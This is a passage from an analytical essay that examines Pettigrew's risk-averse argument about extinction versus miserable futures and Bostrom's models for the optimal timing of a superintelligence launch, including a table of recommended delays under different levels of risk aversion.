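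Another objection is that the theory can override a preference everyone shares. In Pettigrew's example, Ann and Bob both prefer one option, but the other produces more total wellbeing whichever way a coin lands. Pettigrew replies that any plausible theory based only on total wellbeing would also override their preference, including the longtermist's.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the argument. Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any probability of extinction, but it depends on the probability of a miserable future, which nobody has good evidence to estimate within a factor of ten. If that future were ten times less likely, a chooser with an exponent of 1.5 would switch back to the Happy Future Fund.

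The conclusion also depends on which options the funder has. Suppose a third charity could reduce the chance of the miserable future as much as the Quiet End Foundation does, without making extinction more likely. Every risk function would rank it above the Quiet End Foundation, because it protects equally well against the worst outcome without reducing the chance of a good one. For a cautious funder, the argument is therefore a better case for preventing terrible futures than for making extinction more likely.

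### Longer lives for people alive now

Pettigrew's utilities include everyone who might ever live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, most of them will die of ageing or disease, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive the launch. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

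Bostrom's later models let people wait while safety research lowers the risk. People keep dying at the ordinary rate while they wait, but the years they live before the launch count even if it goes wrong. The outcome is therefore a number of quality-adjusted life years, not just success or failure. Bostrom discounts future life at 3% a year, uses a utility function with a constant R, and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today.

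Bostrom takes three values of R from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. The table shows the best delay before launch as R rises.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | R = 0 | R = 0.15 | R = 0.26 | R = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | None | 1.8 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 11.8 months | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 6.7 years | 7.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years |
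| 50% | 50% | 3.2 years | 3.4 years | 3.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 80% | 10% | 11.1 years | 11.9 years | 12.5 years | 13.0 years |

More curvature always means a longer wait in these cases, but the effect is large only where a risk-neutral person would launch at once. Part of the extra delay would occur even if safety never improved, because the utility function is infinitely steep at zero and people therefore gain a lot by securing some life before they take the risk. With a 50% risk, an R of 0.26 and no safety improvement, this function implies a wait of about 1.7 years, whereas Bostrom's table recommends an immediate launch.

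Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results. That is true for the values of the risk-aversion parameter R that he tried, but they are all well below 1. If safety never improves and people must launch now or never, his model implies that they should accept a risk of up to 72% when R is 0, and 56% when it is 0.35. At an R of 0.8 the limit would be about 23%, and it falls to zero as R approaches 1. Health economists' estimates support the lower values of R, but nobody has observed how people choose between ordinary lives and lives of 1,400 years.

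A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that this calculation captures neither. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied to the first commenter that he would not endorse counting only existing people as a complete view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He left the analysis of existential risk for later work. If future generations count, a delay of decades does very little harm compared with the benefit of even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

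For a funder who accepts Bostrom's framework, the speed of safety research matters more than the exact curvature. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising R from 0 to 0.35 lowers the risk at the best launch date from about 25% to 19%. With R at 0.26, research that lowered the risk by 50% a year instead of 10% would cut the risk at launch from 21% to 4% and more than halve the wait.
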